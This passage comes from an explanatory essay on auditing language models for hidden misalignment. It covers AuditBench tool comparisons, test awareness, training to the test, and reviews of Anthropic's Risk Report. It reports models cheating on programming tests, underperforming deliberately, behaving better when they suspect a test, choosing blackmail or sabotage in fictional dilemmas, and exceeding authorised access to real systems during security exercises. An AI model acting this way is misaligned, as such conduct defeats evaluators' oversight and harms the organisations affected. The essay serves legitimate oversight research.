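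Behavioural tools therefore did clearly better than white-box ones, and the three best tools were all behavioural. But the tools in the second and third rows have the same kind of access, and their results differ by at least 16 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the help of a second model. The white-box tools had less of this help. Three of them read activations only from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. A bias about foreign policy, for instance, may barely show in a model's activations until a prompt raises the subject. The comparison therefore partly reflects how well the tools were prepared.

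Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. In models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Even the gain in the easiest models may be slightly overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models with the weaker training and included those models in the results.

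One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In its easiest version, the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with two of the behavioural tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the investigator had this model write messages from users, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

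Good evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same happened with behavioural evidence. Summaries of conversations described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic, but the investigator mistook this for a tendency to flatter people.

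The honesty tool shows how an internal method can create false evidence. Steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. False leads matter even more in a real audit, where there is no answer key and an auditor with ten suspicions would have to find out which of them, if any, was true.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Investigators in AuditBench have to name a behaviour, so it is unsurprising that behavioural tools do well. Identifying the objective behind a behaviour is harder. Someone could notice that Marks and colleagues' model put chocolate in too many recipes without realising that this was connected to reward models. Behavioural evidence can also be insufficient when a model hides an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that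 deliberately underperformed.

White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, may work better on planted behaviours than on faults that emerge during ordinary training. Training a model briefly on one narrow subject changes a small set of representations that researchers can often interpret, whereas a natural fault may have no such compact trace. Natural faults could be easier to find in other ways, since a released model produces a huge number of real conversations and nobody has trained it to deny one particular habit.

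On the benchmark, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 planted behaviours. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind is more like a model with a fault that arose naturally, so success on either is weak evidence that an audit of a new model would work.

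### Models that notice a test

A tester who suspects that a mouse is heading for the corner rather than for the cheese can move the cheese and see where the mouse goes. The tester can't run a similar check on whether a language model behaves well only when it recognises a test, because every situation they set up is a test. They can only make the test harder to recognise or look at records of real use.

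Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in a certain kind of real situation. When a tester simulates that situation, the model recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves perfectly, so it misbehaves in only 1% of tests. A tester who runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't recognise tests, the chance would be 0.003%.

More tests would help if the model recognised them at random, because it would probably miss some. But if something about the format reveals that it is a test, the model will recognise it every time. Repeating the test then won't help, just as repeating a maze test can't show whether an agent is seeking the cheese or the corner if the cheese is always in the corner.

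Researchers have found that many models' activations contain information about whether the model is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes that reliably distinguish test prompts from real use. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this and related work, including evidence that models, especially larger ones, were more deceptive in response to benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations. Recognising a test may therefore make behaviour worse, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always slightly worse than test results.

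A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has information that distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) asked models to make this distinction, then reworded the prompts. The accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on its activations for the original prompts still ranked a random reworded test prompt above a random reworded real one with a probability of at least 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The rewording changed the model's answers without removing the information that the probe used.

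Such a high score doesn't show that the model has a concept of being tested, because test prompts may differ from real ones in subject matter or style, and a probe can learn those differences instead. The same paper found that much of the models' apparent ability to spot tests came from format. When the researchers put test content in the format of real use and real content in the format of tests, the best model scored only 0.622.

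Steering provides some evidence that models also use the information. Changing the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model at several layers raised or lowered the share of harmful requests it complied with by 7.5 percentage points. Random changes had no effect. Changing a single layer at modest strength hardly affected the models' ability to tell tests from real use.

Some models write that they suspect a test, and auditors often look for such remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared what models wrote with what probes found in their activations. The two were related in some settings, but how strongly varied greatly between models and between layers. A model's activations can therefore carry a signal of being tested that its text doesn't mention. In an audit of its own models, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts where the model never wrote that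 it was in a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also examined versions of Olmo, an openly available model, saved at different stages of training. The signal was present before the model was trained to act as an assistant. It grew stronger during training on example answers and then stayed about the same. A model may therefore learn to recognise tests even if its developer never trains it on them, presumably because the text it learned from contains many.

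Developers have begun to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects their results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, describes suppressing internal representations related to recognising artificial situations. Some of these edits increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests. According to a news story by the financial platform Upstox, Anthropic reported a "moderate effect" for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test.

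An increase in misbehaviour after such an edit suggests that the original test results were too favourable. It doesn't prove this, because even an edit with more effect than random ones could work by making the model overlook something else that seemed wrong with the situation. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, the result is reassuring only if the edit really removed the model's awareness, and the single-layer experiment shows how easily a weak edit could mislead evaluators.

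A model may also treat something real as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. The model might have believed that the systems were simulated, or it might have been willing to break into real ones. The break-in alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two predict very different behaviour in future. A tester who doesn't know what an agent believes can't tell what it is willing to do, which was also the problem with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI.

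A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, so the set-up error can't explain this incident. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

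*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so testing had revealed the general tendencies before the company learned that they had affected real systems.

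### Training to the test

Good behaviour in a test is also less informative if the developer has trained the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues measured this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) with a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average.

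The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well. They also tried training on conversations much less like the test, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
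| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models look equally good on this test alone. But training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

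Suppose a tester sees no misbehaviour in 20 runs. A model that misbehaves at the original rate of 22% has only a 0.7% chance of producing this result, so the result would be strong evidence of improvement in a model that had not been trained on similar cases. A model trained on similar cases until it misbehaves in 1% of them has an 82% chance of producing the same result however it behaves in other situations, so the 20 runs would reveal almost nothing about its behaviour there.

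This also happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

After drafting the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The experiment supports their view that the quality of the advice matters, but a model could also learn to produce better reasoning without that reasoning causing its actions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain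 why their methods work.

Some of their other results suggest that the model had learned good behaviour as part of a character called Claude. In a variant of the test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. After training on documents about the constitution, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A tester who always uses the model's usual name could miss that its good behaviour may depend on that name.

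*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer a model's values from its final training. The researchers gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The 100 copies of BERT also diverged, but here the researchers chose the cause.

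Kutasov and colleagues compared behavioural tests, without looking inside the model, and found that training on similar dilemmas had a narrow effect. Behavioural tests can therefore detect training to the test if developers keep some of them out of training. This gets harder over time, because a developer who repeatedly picks the training method that scores best on a held-out test gradually fits the model to that test too. Outsiders may not know how often this has happened. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

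### What evaluators concluded about released models

These problems affect the case a developer can make for a real model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal-only model. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It considered severe misalignment across a wide range of situations very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it had trained the new ones, and its audits. It was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, but still judged the expected harm low.

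Anthropic's argument breaks each kind of risk down into three factors:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Audits mainly provide evidence about the first factor. The second depends partly on what the model can do, so the risk can be low even if audits leave a lot of doubt about the model's goals. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

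METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

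METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent audit of the models. Anthropic had the right to block or redact METR's review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking the text.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also accepts that the risk from these models was low but objects to several of the arguments. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts as less of a threat than misalignment that appears everywhere, but Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested. Awareness of tests would also undermine audits most when a model was dangerously misaligned. And because Anthropic knows what its audits measure, its training may gradually improve the results even if it never trains on the audits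 directly.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes in its report. The company found the security incidents only after looking back through about 141,000 test transcripts, and it missed one in that search. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The larger search is better evidence than the original monitoring, but Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, which are much easier to recognise than a hidden objective.

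Limited capability is a reasonable basis for judging the models that Anthropic had in July. Testers can often measure what a model can do more directly than what it is trying to do, although a model that deliberately underperforms would make those measurements unreliable too. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if testers learn nothing more about their goals. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But with much greater access to Anthropic's private data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
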